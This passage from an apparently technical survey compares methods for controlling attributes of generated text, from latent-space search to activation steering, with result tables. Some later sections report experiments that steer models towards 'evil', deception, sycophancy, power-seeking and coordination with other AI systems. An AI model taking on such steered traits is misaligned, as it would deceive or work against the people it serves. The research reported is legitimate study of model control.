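$$dz=\tfrac12\beta(t)\Big[\sum_i\alpha_i\nabla\log\pi(z\mid a_i)-\sum_{i\neq j}\delta_{ij}\nabla\big(\log\pi(z\mid a_i)-\log\pi(z\mid a_j)\big)\Big]dt$$

The first sum moves z towards all the wanted attributes, and the second balances them. If the log-density of positive exceeds that of sports by more than 0.00008, δ is 0.3 for positive over sports and 0.01 for sports over positive. The difference of 0.29 pushes z back towards the surface where the two densities are equal. When the densities are practically equal, both values are 0.01 and the two terms cancel. The PriorControl paper calls this the method of Lagrange multipliers, but the coefficients are fixed in advance, so it is closer to a penalty that switches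 on and off.

If the constraint held exactly, the weights αᵢ would not matter, because they add up to 1 and all multiply the same log-density on the constraint surface. Equal weights should then do as well as tuned ones, which would be easy to test.

The climb also removes almost all the randomness. If the spreads are equal and the constraint is left out, the equation multiplies the distance between z and the weighted mean of the centres by e^(−s/σ²), where s is the integral of ½β(t). With the paper's settings, s is about 5 and σ about 0.79, so the factor is roughly 0.0003, and a sample that starts 10 units away ends up 0.003 units away. All the texts for one combination of attributes then come from practically the same latent vector, as they do for a single attribute when the spread λ is zero.

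### Results on the eight combinations

The averages over the eight combinations of the shared test are:

| Method | Average relevance | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxic | Perplexity | Distinctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 81.4% | 76.1% | 73.8% | 94.2% | 116.6 | 75.1 |
| Intersection search | 87.4% | 86.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 28.4 | 49.5 |
| PriorControl, weighted mean | 89.9% | 88.0% | 87.4% | 94.3% | 34.7 | 55.5 |
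| PriorControl, climb without constraint | 91.8% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 95.5% | 29.9 | 52.1 |
| PriorControl, climb with constraint | 92.2% | 92.5% | 89.3% | 94.9% | 29.6 | 51.6 |

Most of the gain from optimization appears without the constraint. The PriorControl paper gives two reasons for this gain. Some samples from the weighted mix had low density, and the weighted mean slightly misses the best point because the spreads differ between dimensions. The first reason is probably more important, since the spreads differ so little and a narrower spread would produce the observed fall in perplexity and distinctness. Sampling the weighted mean with λ = 0 would separate the two effects.

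Human raters also preferred the search to GeDi, giving it 3.47 out of 5 for sentiment against GeDi's 2.96, 3.39 against 2.72 for topic, and 3.69 against 3.08 for fluency. But a text with the right attributes can still make little sense. One positive sports text from the search praised the Houston Astros, a baseball team, for their "outstanding offensive line", a term from American football.

The averages hide large differences between combinations. Each cell below gives the relevance for sentiment and then for topic, in per cent:

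| Target | GeDi | Search | PriorControl, weighted mean | PriorControl, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative, world | 94.7 / 80.0 | 69.7 / 71.7 | 94.6 / 90.2 | 97.9 / 98.3 |
| negative, sports | 84.2 / 74.8 | 78.6 / 80.0 | 96.5 / 97.4 | 98.4 / 98.5 |
| negative, business | 94.9 / 75.7 | 99.9 / 96.7 | 91.4 / 88.5 | 97.3 / 96.9 |
| negative, sci/tech | 90.6 / 80.1 | 92.8 / 98.0 | 99.6 / 97.1 | 99.9 / 99.7 |
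| positive, world | 53.7 / 61.4 | 80.5 / 58.0 | 79.5 / 80.1 | 89.5 / 79.4 |
| positive, sports | 60.5 / 74.3 | 84.7 / 86.6 | 82.4 / 79.5 | 84.5 / 73.7 |
| positive, business | 57.6 / 54.3 | 87.6 / 91.7 | 65.6 / 72.5 | 74.2 / 73.1 |
| positive, sci/tech | 72.3 / 90.2 | 99.7 / 96.1 | 94.3 / 93.8 | 98.0 / 95.2 |

PriorControl leads in sentiment and topic only because of its results on the negative targets. On the four positive targets, the search averages 88 per cent for sentiment and 83 per cent for topic, compared with 87 and 80 per cent for PriorControl with constrained optimization.

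The gap is widest for positive business news, and with 175 texts per combination, it is too large to be explained by chance. Because the attributes were scored separately, the scores give only a range for the share of texts that have both. That range is 79 to 88 per cent for the search and 47 to 73 per cent for PriorControl with optimization.

Positive business news is difficult for other methods too. Contrastive prefixes reach 93.5 per cent relevance for business alone, but only 41.7 per cent when the text must also be positive. Gu and colleagues attribute the search's success to its ability to find the few positive business reports in the training data and generate text from the region around them. A single Gaussian for all business news does not represent such a small group of sentences separately.

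The PriorControl paper suggests that the density estimate for business may be poor. It also looked for an explanation in the distances between the centres, but business combines better with negative even though it lies closer to positive (the average difference per dimension is 0.13 for positive and 0.18 for negative). The same is true of sci/tech on this measure. The distance between two centres is evidently a poor guide to how well their attributes combine.

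The constraint mainly changes the balance between attributes. For positive text about sports, it raises sentiment relevance from 75.6 to 84.5 per cent and lowers topic relevance from 83.7 to 73.7 per cent.

### Weights tuned by hand

All these results depend on weights that the researchers tuned by hand for each combination. Gu and colleagues tried up to 8 settings per combination for the search and up to 10 for PriorControl, where they also chose the spread. Some of the final choices, in the order sentiment, topic, non-toxic, were:

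| Target | Search | PriorControl | PriorControl's λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative, business | 2 : 8 : 1 | 2 : 16 : 1 | 0.5 |
| negative, sci/tech | 3 : 1 : 3 | 2 : 1 : 5 | 0.5 |
| positive, world | 2 : 12 : 1 | 14 : 16 : 0.2 | 0.2 |
| positive, business | 2 : 9 : 1 | 20 : 26 : 0.2 | 0.1 |

The attribute weights are far from equal. For positive world news, the topic gets 80 per cent of the weight in the search's weighted mean. Sci/tech needs much less weight than the other topics, perhaps because it alone overlaps broadly with both sentiments. PriorControl gives non-toxicity less than 1 per cent of the weight for positive world, sports and business texts, yet at least 94 per cent of them are non-toxic, because favourable texts are seldom abusive.

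At the λ values used, little of each distribution remains. For positive business text, the mixing formula with λ = 0.1 puts the samples only about 1.6 units from their centre, compared with about 13 units in the main single-attribute test.

Tuning also makes the scores somewhat too high. The researchers judged each setting by generating texts and scoring them, and neither paper describes using separate openings for tuning. With 175 texts, the average of the three relevance scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If eight settings were equally good, the best of them would score about 2 points too high by chance. That is close to the difference between the search and PriorControl's weighted mean, but far less than the gap between either of them and GeDi.

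Each new aspect multiplies the number of combinations, so hand-tuning soon becomes impractical. Eight trials for each of 40 combinations would mean 320 runs. Liu and colleagues automated this step in their 2024 system, MAGIC, with a grid search over three sentiment weights and a range of topic weights. They selected the weights for the search and for PriorControl in the same way.

### Correlated attributes and MAGIC

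MAGIC deals with attributes that tend to occur together. News about wars and inflation is mostly negative, so a system that learns "world" or "business" from such articles may learn negativity along with the topic. Liu and colleagues try to separate the two. Two small networks split the encoder's output into a topic factor and a sentiment factor, and the latent vector is their sum:

$$Z=h^{\text{topic}}+h^{\text{sentiment}}$$

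Three losses separate the topic factor from the sentiment factor. The first requires a classifier to recognize the topic from the topic factor and the sentiment from the sentiment factor. The second exchanges sentiment factors between sentences that have the same sentiment but different topics. For example, a negative sentence about business might receive the sentiment factor of a negative sentence about sports, and GPT-2 must still rebuild the original business sentence. The sentiment factor therefore cannot carry much information about the topic.

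The third loss uses a counterfactual vector, which represents the negative business report with its sentiment changed to positive. This vector is the sum of the report's topic factor and the sentiment factor of a positive sentence. Because no positive version of the report exists for comparison, the loss pulls the vector towards the average of real positive business reports until it is within a fixed distance.

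During training, MAGIC includes these vectors as additional examples in the classification and gap losses. It also draws a sentence of the opposite sentiment for every news item it samples. During generation, it creates more of these vectors with the wanted combination of attributes, then runs a version of the intersection search on the enlarged set.

Liu and colleagues tested this on their version of the news data, which has seven negative items for every three positive ones, and on the original data, which they call balanced. The PriorControl results here use constrained optimization. The last two columns give sentiment and topic relevance for positive business news, in per cent.

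| Method | Average, balanced | Average, skewed | Positive business, balanced | Positive business, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection search | 87.4% | 83.8% | 87.6 / 91.7 | 53.1 / 49.4 |
| *MacLaSa* | 88.2% | 84.7% | 50.1 / 85.7 | 67.7 / 73.7 |
| PriorControl | 92.2% | 86.2% | 74.2 / 73.1 | 76.4 / 42.1 |
| MAGIC | 92.9% | 92.6% | 84.0 / 68.0 | 86.9 / 64.8 |

On skewed data, MAGIC leads PriorControl by 6.4 points. Human raters also scored it higher for having the right attributes, with an average of 3.80 out of 5 compared with 3.44. On balanced data, the lead is only 0.7 points and the human ratings are almost equal, at 3.84 and 3.82. A 0.7-point lead means little, because reproductions of the same method vary by more. For example, LatentOps averages 85.5 per cent in this comparison but 81.6 per cent in the PriorControl paper.

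The search's scores for positive business news fall by more than 30 points on both measures when the data are skewed. This supports the criticism in *MacLaSa* that the search is unstable because sentences with several wanted attributes are rare. The search generates text from the neighbourhood of those few sentences, so it does worse when they become scarcer. With balanced data, though, it still handles this combination better than MAGIC does.

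Much of MAGIC's success comes from the extra vectors at generation time. Without them, its average on skewed data falls from 92.6 to 86.9 per cent, about the level of PriorControl. Leaving the counterfactual vectors out of the training losses lowers the average by only 2.1 points. Leaving out either of the two losses that exchange sentiment factors lowers it more, by 8.0 points for the loss that rebuilds the original sentence and 9.6 for the one that reverses the sentiment.

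Liu and colleagues tested the separation directly, with good results for topic. When they replaced the sentiment factor with one from another topic, topic relevance fell from 90.7 to 83.4 per cent for world news and by less than 3 points for the other topics. Before the factors were reversed, only 67.5 per cent of the texts generated from positive news were positive, while 99.4 per cent of those generated from negative news were negative. Reversing the factors lowered these shares to 60.6 and 98.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to a bias towards negative text that GPT-2 acquired in pretraining.

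MAGIC needs sentiment labels for the news items, which come from a DeBERTa classifier trained on Yelp reviews. The test scores sentiment with the same kind of classifier, so MAGIC trains on labels similar to the test's, an advantage the other latent-space methods lack. The human ratings make it unlikely that this explains MAGIC's whole lead on skewed data. MAGIC's texts have higher perplexity than PriorControl's (43 against 34 on skewed data and 55 against 30 on balanced data), although the raters found the two about equally fluent.

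### Combinations absent from training

The news collection contains positive sports reports, although nobody has labelled them as positive. The shared test therefore shows whether a method can find a combination in its data, not whether it can produce a new one. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces CompMCTG, a benchmark for new combinations. It uses four collections of reviews in which every text has labels for all aspects. The number of combinations ranges from 8, for sentiment and product type, to 40, for sentiment, cuisine, tense and the writer's gender.

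The benchmark withholds some combinations from training but makes sure that each single attribute still occurs. A system might see positive reviews in the past tense and negative ones in the present tense, and then have to write a positive review in the present tense. There are three ways of dividing the data:

- Hold-Out removes one combination and repeats the test for each combination in turn.
- ACD, short for Attribute Compound Divergence, removes half of the combinations, chosen so that pairs of attributes common in one half are rare in the other.
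- Few-Shot keeps the smallest number of combinations that covers every attribute, which is 5 out of 40 in the largest case.

For the ACD split, Zhong and colleagues compute how often each pair of attributes occurs in the two halves, which gives two frequency distributions p and q. They then exchange combinations between the halves to increase the divergence

$$D=1-\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

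where k runs over the pairs and α is a constant between 0 and 1. The choice of halves matters. With random halves of the largest collection, two of the methods showed almost no loss on new combinations, but with the ACD split they lost 2 and 6 per cent of their accuracy.

Like the other tests of combined attributes described here, which date from 2022 to 2024, the benchmark uses GPT-2 medium. Accuracy is the average over all aspects, as judged by classifiers. Each cell gives the accuracy on combinations seen in training and then on new ones, in per cent:

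| Method | Hold-Out | ACD | Few-Shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection search | 84.8 / 55.6 | 85.5 / 49.5 | 87.8 / 51.5 |
| PriorControl | 73.6 / 49.9 | 78.2 / 50.1 | 85.2 / 51.7 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 83.8 / 80.4 | 81.2 / 69.8 | 79.9 / 57.6 |
| DCG | 79.7 / 76.7 | 78.4 / 67.7 | 78.9 / 59.3 |
| CTRL | 78.9 / 75.1 | 77.8 / 70.0 | 77.9 / 65.9 |
| FUDGE | 59.4 / 42.1 | 57.2 / 41.5 | 58.0 / 40.9 |

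CTRL fine-tunes the whole generator on texts that begin with codes for their attributes, while DCG trains a small network that turns such codes into prompts for a frozen GPT-2. Both learn from full combinations of labels, as the contrastive prefixes do here.

The two latent-space methods lose the most accuracy on new combinations. The search has the highest accuracy on seen combinations in every split, but loses 34 per cent of it in Hold-Out and 42 per cent in ACD. Zhong and colleagues report an average loss of 22.3 per cent for the search, but applying their formula to their scores gives 38.3 per cent. PriorControl's average loss is 34.1 per cent. Given the number of attributes in each aspect, text generated without regard to the requested attributes would average about 41 per cent accuracy, so accuracies near 50 per cent on new combinations show very little control.

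Human raters saw the same decline. In the ACD split, they gave the search's texts 4.44 out of 5 for matching seen combinations of attributes and 2.42 for matching new ones.

Zhong and colleagues explain that the overlaps in an attribute space come from training sentences that already have both attributes. In one of their Few-Shot splits, the training data consist of negative reviews of films, hotels and tablets and positive reviews of cars. Positive sentiment and the topic of cars always occur together, so the data don't distinguish them. Nothing in training extends the region for "positive" towards films, so a search for positive film reviews finds no overlap between the two regions.

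Untuned weights are probably not the main cause. Zhong and colleagues set all the search's weights to 1, and it still reached at least 85 per cent on seen combinations. This also suggests that the extreme weights in the shared test partly compensate for its mixture of film reviews, news and online comments.

To reduce the loss, Zhong and colleagues propose Meta-MCTG, a training procedure for methods that learn from full combinations. It builds practice with new combinations into every training step. The program takes a batch B of texts and a second batch B′ that recombines the attributes found in B. If B contains positive sports texts in the past tense and negative film texts in the present tense, B′ could contain positive film texts in the past tense. The program makes a temporary copy of the trainable parameters θ, improves the copy on B with one gradient step of size η, and tests it on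 B′. It then updates the original parameters to reduce

$$\mathcal L(\theta;B)+\lambda\,\mathcal L\big(\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal L(\theta;B);\,B'\big)$$

The second term penalizes changes that help with the combinations in B but not with recombinations of the same attributes. The weight λ was 0.01 in most cases and is unrelated to PriorControl's spread.

The procedure raised accuracy on new combinations in 17 of 18 comparisons using CTRL, DCG and contrastive prefixes. The largest gain was 3.6 points, for CTRL on one ACD split, but the average was only 0.9. The procedure cannot be used on the Few-Shot split because the training data contain too few combinations to form the second batch.

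## Moving the generator's own hidden activations

The latent-space methods described so far depend on a trained encoder, and they gave little control over combinations of attributes missing from the encoder's training data. Much recent work drops the encoder and uses the vectors that each layer of the language model computes for each token. These hidden vectors already differ on average between, for example, toxic and harmless text. Activation steering treats them as the latent space and changes them during generation, while the model's weights stay fixed.

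Gu and colleagues' system represents a whole sentence as one vector of 768 numbers. Google's Gemma-2-2B computes a vector of 2,304 numbers for each token in each of its 26 layers, so a 50-token text has 50 vectors per layer. In Gemma, an attribute is therefore a distribution over the hidden states of single tokens. Many tokens, such as "the" or a comma, have little to do with the attribute.

### The difference of means

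To find a steering vector for detoxification, a program runs the frozen model on toxic and non-toxic comments and averages the hidden states at one layer. With m_S for the toxic average and m_T for the non-toxic one, the steering vector is the difference of means Δ. During generation, the program adds a multiple of Δ to every hidden state x at that layer:

$$\Delta=m_T-m_S,\qquad x'=x+\alpha\Delta$$

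Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, describes this shift as an optimal-transport map. Optimal transport turns one distribution into another while moving the points by the smallest possible average squared distance. Suppose that toxic states X and non-toxic states Y follow Gaussians with different means and the same covariance. However the toxic states are paired with non-toxic ones, the average squared distance is

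$$\mathbb E\lVert Y-X\rVert^2=\lVert\Delta\rVert^2+\mathbb E\big\lVert(Y-m_T)-(X-m_S)\big\rVert^2\;\ge\;\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

The last term is zero only if Y = X + Δ. Adding Δ to the toxic Gaussian produces the non-toxic one, so the shift is optimal. The same argument applies to any two distributions, Gaussian or not, if one is a shifted copy of the other.

The shift is optimal for toxic states, but during generation it moves every state, including harmless ones. It reaches the non-toxic average at α = 1, but the largest reductions in toxicity come at higher strengths, such as the α = 3 that Makarov tested, so optimal transport justifies the direction of the shift better than its size.

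### Activation transport and feedback between layers

If toxic states are more spread out than non-toxic ones, a shift leaves them too spread out. Activation Transport, or AcT, which Rodriguez and colleagues published in 2025, can correct this for each coordinate of the hidden state separately. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, reimplemented it by solving a one-dimensional transport problem for each coordinate, which amounts to pairing the sorted values of the two groups, and fitting a straight line to the pairs. For Gaussian coordinates, the line is

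$$x_j'=m_{T,j}+\frac{\sigma_{T,j}}{\sigma_{S,j}}\,(x_j-m_{S,j})$$

Suppose a coordinate has mean 2 and standard deviation 2 in toxic text, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in non-toxic text. A value of 6 is two standard deviations above the toxic mean. Mean-AcT, which only shifts values, moves it to 4, which is four standard deviations above the non-toxic mean. Linear-AcT, which also rescales them, moves it to 2, which is two standard deviations above that mean. Neither method accounts for correlations between coordinates when computing the map.

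AcT usually intervenes in many layers, and changing one layer alters the input to all later layers. The sequential version therefore fits the change for the first layer, applies it, measures the difference of means that remains at the next layer, and repeats this for each later layer.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat this as a control problem in which the layers play the part of time. The error rₖ is the difference of means remaining at layer k, and Mean-AcT applies a correction proportional to it. Such a correction can leave a permanent error. If each layer adds an error of 1 and the correction removes half of the current error, the error settles at 2, where the two cancel. Engineers solve this problem with a PID controller, which adds an integral term for accumulated past errors and a derivative term for the latest change:

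$$u_k=w_P\,r_k+w_I\,(r_0+r_1+\dots+r_{k-1})+w_D\,(r_k-r_{k-1})$$

The constants w_P, w_I and w_D set the weight of each term, and uₖ replaces rₖ as the steering vector. The integral term grows until it cancels the constant disturbance, and the derivative term limits the overshoot that this can cause. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the integral term removes the part of the disturbance that steering can reach. However, the proof describes the error after it has settled over many layers, and Gemma-2-2B has only 26 layers.

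The toxicity test of the PID-AcT method used 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows the percentage of continuations rated toxic by a classifier and, separately, by a language model acting as judge. It also shows the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia sentences.

| Method | Gemma2-2B: classifier | Judge | Perplexity | Llama3-8B: classifier | Judge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
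| No steering | 4.17 | 13.42 | 13.98 | 5.80 | 15.00 | 9.06 |
| Mean-AcT | 1.12 | 5.20 | 14.53 | 1.78 | 6.56 | 9.36 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.95 | 5.37 | 14.75 | 1.87 | 6.55 | 9.35 |
| Mean-AcT, sequential | 0.68 | 3.23 | 14.92 | 1.21 | 5.09 | 9.83 |
| Linear-AcT, sequential | 1.00 | 4.13 | 14.98 | 1.68 | 6.47 | 9.48 |
| PID-AcT | 0.51 | 2.90 | 15.22 | 0.72 | 4.36 | 9.56 |

As measured by the classifier, PID-AcT reduced toxicity by a factor of 8.2 on Gemma2-2B and 8.1 on Llama3-8B. Nguyen and colleagues say the judge also found reductions of this size, but the judge's percentages work out to factors of only 4.6 and 3.4.

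Without the controller, sequential Mean-AcT already achieves at least 90 per cent of PID-AcT's reduction on both models, as measured by the classifier, and the two methods' error ranges overlap. Linear-AcT, which also rescales the coordinates, did worse than Mean-AcT when both were sequential. Fitting the layers in order brought a clearer benefit than adding the controller or rescaling.

### One vector or many clusters

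A single vector moves the hidden states of insults, threats and obscenities in the same direction, although these states may lie in different regions. CHaRS, which Abdullaev and colleagues introduced in 2026, gives each region its own displacement. Makarov's October 2026 study examines what this adds.

The method first divides the toxic states into clusters with centres μᵢ and the non-toxic states into clusters with centres νⱼ. The toxic clusters contain shares pᵢ of their points, and the non-toxic ones contain shares qⱼ. A transport plan π then specifies how much of each toxic cluster goes to each non-toxic cluster, with a preference for nearby ones. The displacement Dᵢ of a toxic cluster leads from its centre to the average of its destinations, and a hidden state x moves along a mixture of these displacements:

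$$D_i=\frac1{p_i}\sum_j\pi_{ij}\,\nu_j-\mu_i,\qquad d(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,D_i$$

The weights wᵢ(x) add up to 1 and are largest for the clusters nearest to x. Suppose, in one dimension, that 80 per cent of toxic states need to move by −1 and the rest by −6. The difference of means moves every state by −2, which is too far for most and not far enough for the rest.

The average of −2 does not depend on the plan. Makarov proves that for any plan that respects the cluster sizes,

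$$\sum_i p_iD_i=\sum_j\Big(\sum_i\pi_{ij}\Big)\nu_j-\sum_i p_i\mu_i=\sum_j q_j\nu_j-m_S=m_T-m_S=\Delta$$

If the weights wᵢ(x) equal the cluster shares pᵢ, every state moves by Δ and the clusters make no difference. This nearly happens in the released CHaRS code for toxicity. The code builds four clusters from averages of whole texts, which lie close together and far from any single token, so the weights hardly vary. The average displacement differs from Δ by less than 3 per cent. With the code applied at every layer, CHaRS and Mean-AcT were statistically equivalent in all eight tests of toxicity and perplexity.

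Makarov then built a more selective map from the hidden states of single tokens, with 32 clusters and weights concentrated on the nearest ones. The test used 3,000 toxic openings with Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B. At α = 3, the difference of means already removed 76 to 85 per cent of the toxicity. The table compares it with four clustered maps at that strength. A stronger push lowers toxicity but damages fluency, so Makarov also adjusted the strength of the difference of means to match the clustered map's toxicity, then compared their perplexity.

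| Map | Gemma: toxicity, equal strength | Gemma: perplexity, matched toxicity | Granite: toxicity, equal strength | Granite: perplexity, matched toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS code settings | +2% | −1.4% | +1% | −0.3% |
| Selective, 4 clusters | −31% | −2.9% | −18% | +1.9% |
| Selective, 32 clusters | −39% | −7.2% | −61% | −12.5% |
| Nearly constant, 32 clusters | −30% | −2.0% | −29% | −7.5% |

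With 32 clusters, the selective map modestly outperforms one vector at matched toxicity. Across strengths 2 and 3, its perplexity was 3 to 7 per cent lower on Gemma and 7 to 13 per cent lower on Granite. The map in the last row uses the same clusters and plan but gives almost every token the same push, and it also outperforms the difference of means, so part of the gain may come from a better single direction. Makarov did not test the obvious candidate for that direction, a single vector equal to the selective map's average push.

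The result also depends on which classifier measures toxicity. On Granite, the advantage held under two other classifiers, but on Gemma it held under only one of them, and only at α = 3. Makarov chose the settings using pilot runs on the same openings, which may make the selective map look somewhat better than it is.

A blurred transport plan, which sends every toxic cluster to nearly the same place, badly degraded the text produced with the selective map. At α = 3 on Gemma, the share of distinct four-word sequences within a text was 0.53, compared with about 0.9 for the difference of means. Perplexity did not reflect this degradation and even improved from 7.0 to 6.5 as α rose from 2 to 3, because the repeated fragments were easy to predict.

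### Velocity fields over hidden states

Two methods from May 2026 replace the fixed displacement with a differential equation. The first, FLAS, comes from Jin and colleagues. It trains one network to compute a velocity v from the current hidden state h, the time t and a written description c of the wanted concept, and moves the state in N small steps:

$$h_{k+1}=h_k+\frac TN\,v\Big(h_k,\frac{kT}N,c\Big)$$

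The total time T sets the steering strength. If v were the same everywhere, the steps would add up to T times a fixed vector, which is ordinary steering with α = T. Because v depends on the state, the activations of different tokens can move in different directions and along curved paths.

FLAS trains the network to make the frozen model predict texts that express the concept. It is not optimal transport, because it has no target distribution of hidden states. The loss is the usual next-token loss plus 0.1 times a penalty that keeps the velocities for different concepts from pointing the same way. The network is about the size of one extra transformer layer, with 98 million parameters for Gemma-2-2B. After training on examples of about 16,000 concepts, it can steer towards concepts it has not seen.

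Jin and colleagues tested FLAS on AxBench, a benchmark of concepts such as "phrases indicating time indicators or duration". A language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, instruction following and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three. On unseen concepts, FLAS scored 1.02 with Gemma-2-2B, 1.11 with Gemma-2-9B and 0.96 with Qwen3-4B. On the two Gemma models, the difference of means scored 0.18 and 0.32, and Linear-AcT at one layer scored 0.14 and 0.27, even though both methods had examples of each concept to learn from.

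The early steps of the network's paths pointed in quite different directions from the later ones. The displacements of different tokens had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29, whereas a fixed vector would give 1. But the paths' curvature explains only a small part of the improvement, since a version with a single step already scored 0.84 on Gemma-2-2B. Most of the gain over the difference of means must therefore come from the trained, state-dependent displacement. The tests did not cover toxicity.

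The second method, *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), does model a distribution of hidden states. It trains a network on them by flow matching, which *LaDiR* uses on text vectors, and minimizes the squared error of the predicted velocity. The network also receives the layer, the token's position and a written condition such as "Be helpful". Time runs from noise at t = 0 to a real hidden state at t = 1. To edit a hidden state, UniSteer runs the flow backwards from t = 1 to an intermediate time τ under a condition that describes the current state, then forwards to t = 1 under the wanted condition. A smaller τ removes more of the original state and makes the edit stronger. If both conditions were the same, the state would return to where it started, apart from numerical error.

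Shi and colleagues trained a network on about 270,000 examples for each of three models. For the traits "evil", sycophancy and hallucination, a judge gave these average scores out of 100:

| Model | No steering | Difference of means | UniSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.4 | 67.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.1 | 28.0 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1 | 80.7 | 81.8 |

The advantage is large on one model and small on the other two. On AxBench concepts, UniSteer scored higher than a separately trained low-rank edit on both Qwen models but lower on Llama (0.36 versus 0.42). Shi and colleagues tuned the number of solver steps and the guidance strength for each model and benchmark, so these scores are what the method can reach with tuning.

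The UniSteer paper uses its method to detect toxicity but does not try to reduce it. UniSteer runs a text's hidden state backwards and forwards under the condition "toxic", then again under "non-toxic", and picks the condition that reconstructs the state better. It classified 80 to 85 per cent of texts correctly. This is somewhat puzzling, because an exact solver would reconstruct the state perfectly under either condition. The classification must therefore rely on numerical errors, which are apparently smaller when the condition fits.

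### Interference between steering vectors

The simplest way to steer several attributes is to add their vectors. If v₁ to v_K are the vectors and αₖ their strengths, the hidden state moves in the direction of attribute j by

$$\alpha_j\lVert v_j\rVert+\sum_{k\ne j}\alpha_k\lVert v_k\rVert\cos\theta_{jk}$$

where θⱼₖ is the angle between two vectors. Only perpendicular vectors leave each other alone. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone in Llama-3.2-3B, and of 0.46 between casual and empathetic. With equal lengths, adding the first pair leaves each attribute with 55 per cent of its intended push, and adding the second gives each 146 per cent.

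Unequal vector lengths make this worse. Among five personality traits, the longest vector was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If two vectors differed by that factor and had a cosine of −0.45, adding both would move the attribute with the shorter vector by 1 − 2.8 × 0.45 = −0.26 times that vector's length, away from its target.

ORBIT replaces the sum with a rotation. It finds the subspace that the attributes' directions span and splits each hidden state h into a part h_in inside it and a part h_⊥ outside. The attributes that the token currently opposes determine a common direction t, and the program turns the inside part to point that way:

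$$g_k=\max(0,-h\cdot b_k),\qquad t=\frac{\sum_k g_kb_k}{\lVert\sum_k g_kb_k\rVert},\qquad h'=\lVert h_{\text{in}}\rVert\,t+h_\perp$$

Here bₖ is the direction of attribute k, scaled to length 1. The rotation preserves the length of the hidden state and leaves a token unchanged if it opposes none of the attributes. An optional step then adds a small push towards the weak attributes.

The formula can erase one attribute while correcting another. Suppose two attributes have perpendicular directions and a token has the values −3 and 4 along them. Only the first needs correction, so t points along the first direction and the rotation changes the values to 5 and 0.

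In practice, ORBIT still controlled several attributes better than addition did. A judge rated each wanted trait from 0 to 10 and coherence from 0 to 100. For pairs drawn from deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy, the averages were:

| Model | Trait score: unsteered | Summed vectors | ORBIT | Coherence: unsteered | Summed vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 | 93.3 | 88.0 | 89.0 |
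| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.66 | 1.69 | 3.44 | 93.9 | 83.9 | 89.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.69 | 2.27 | 3.36 | 92.9 | 87.8 | 89.7 |

With three conversational tones at once, ORBIT's advantage nearly disappeared, and summed vectors had a slightly higher average score on two of the three models. Ghasemi and colleagues apply ORBIT at every layer but add the summed vectors only at selected layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotation.

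Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, keep the steering vectors but change how far each one moves the hidden state. They first clip the range of steering strengths. To do this, they measure a trait at many strengths, find the interval around zero in which it rises steadily, and rescale that interval to run from −1 to 1. For a vector that controls the desire for power, the useful range was only about −0.6 to 0.5, and steering beyond it had little further effect or reversed the trend.

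Ordinary steering moves every state by the same amount, so states that start at different positions along the steering vector also end at different positions. The second correction, a parameterized version of steering, measures where each state lies along the vector and moves it exactly to the chosen position. If two traits are correlated, however, setting the second disturbs the first.

The third correction, which the paper calls orthogonalization, removes this dependence on order. With the steering vectors as the columns of a matrix U, the program writes each hidden state as

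$$x=r+Uz$$

where r is perpendicular to all the vectors and z contains one coordinate per trait. It then sets all the coordinates at once. Despite the name, the vectors themselves do not become perpendicular, because changing coordinate j still moves the state along the original vector uⱼ. The method only works out jointly how far to go along each one.

Most tests used multiple-choice questions and Llama 2 7B, with traits such as power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. For pairs of correlated traits (cosines between 0.62 and 0.87), Ogasawara and colleagues measured how much the score on one trait varied as they changed the strength of the other. The average standard deviation was 1.51 with summed vectors and 0.83 with the joint method. When they set the traits one after the other, it was 0.98 for the first trait and 0.36 for the last. The joint method treats the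 traits equally, but its average interference is no lower than the sequential method's.

With the second trait held at −1, the controllable range of the first trait's score also widened, from 1.55 to 3.22 points. Setting the traits in sequence gave the same range, so the gain came from setting values rather than from orthogonalization.

The range made a large difference on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B preferred the non-toxic answer in 89 per cent of cases. Steering with unclipped vectors reduced this to 47 per cent, and clipping raised it to 81 per cent, still below the unsteered model. The parameterized method reached 96 per cent and its orthogonal version 95 per cent.

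For some combinations of attributes, none of these corrections works. When Ogasawara and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy and increase warmth, summed vectors lowered the warmth score from 61.5 to 30.0, and the orthogonal parameterized method lowered it to 43.0. Both reduced sycophancy from 85.0 to 51.5. The training data contained almost no hidden states that were warm but not sycophantic. An attribute space has the same problem when its regions do not overlap, and changing the coordinates does not add the missing examples.

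UniSteer avoids adding vectors by putting all the constraints into one written condition. With up to ten constraints per request, it raised the share of answers that met every automatically checked constraint from 5.6 to 6.8 per cent on Llama-3.2-1B, from 5.0 to 6.6 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 10.4 to 13.1 on Qwen2.5-7B. With up to five constraints, it brought no gain on the largest model.

### Effects on fluency and unrelated tasks

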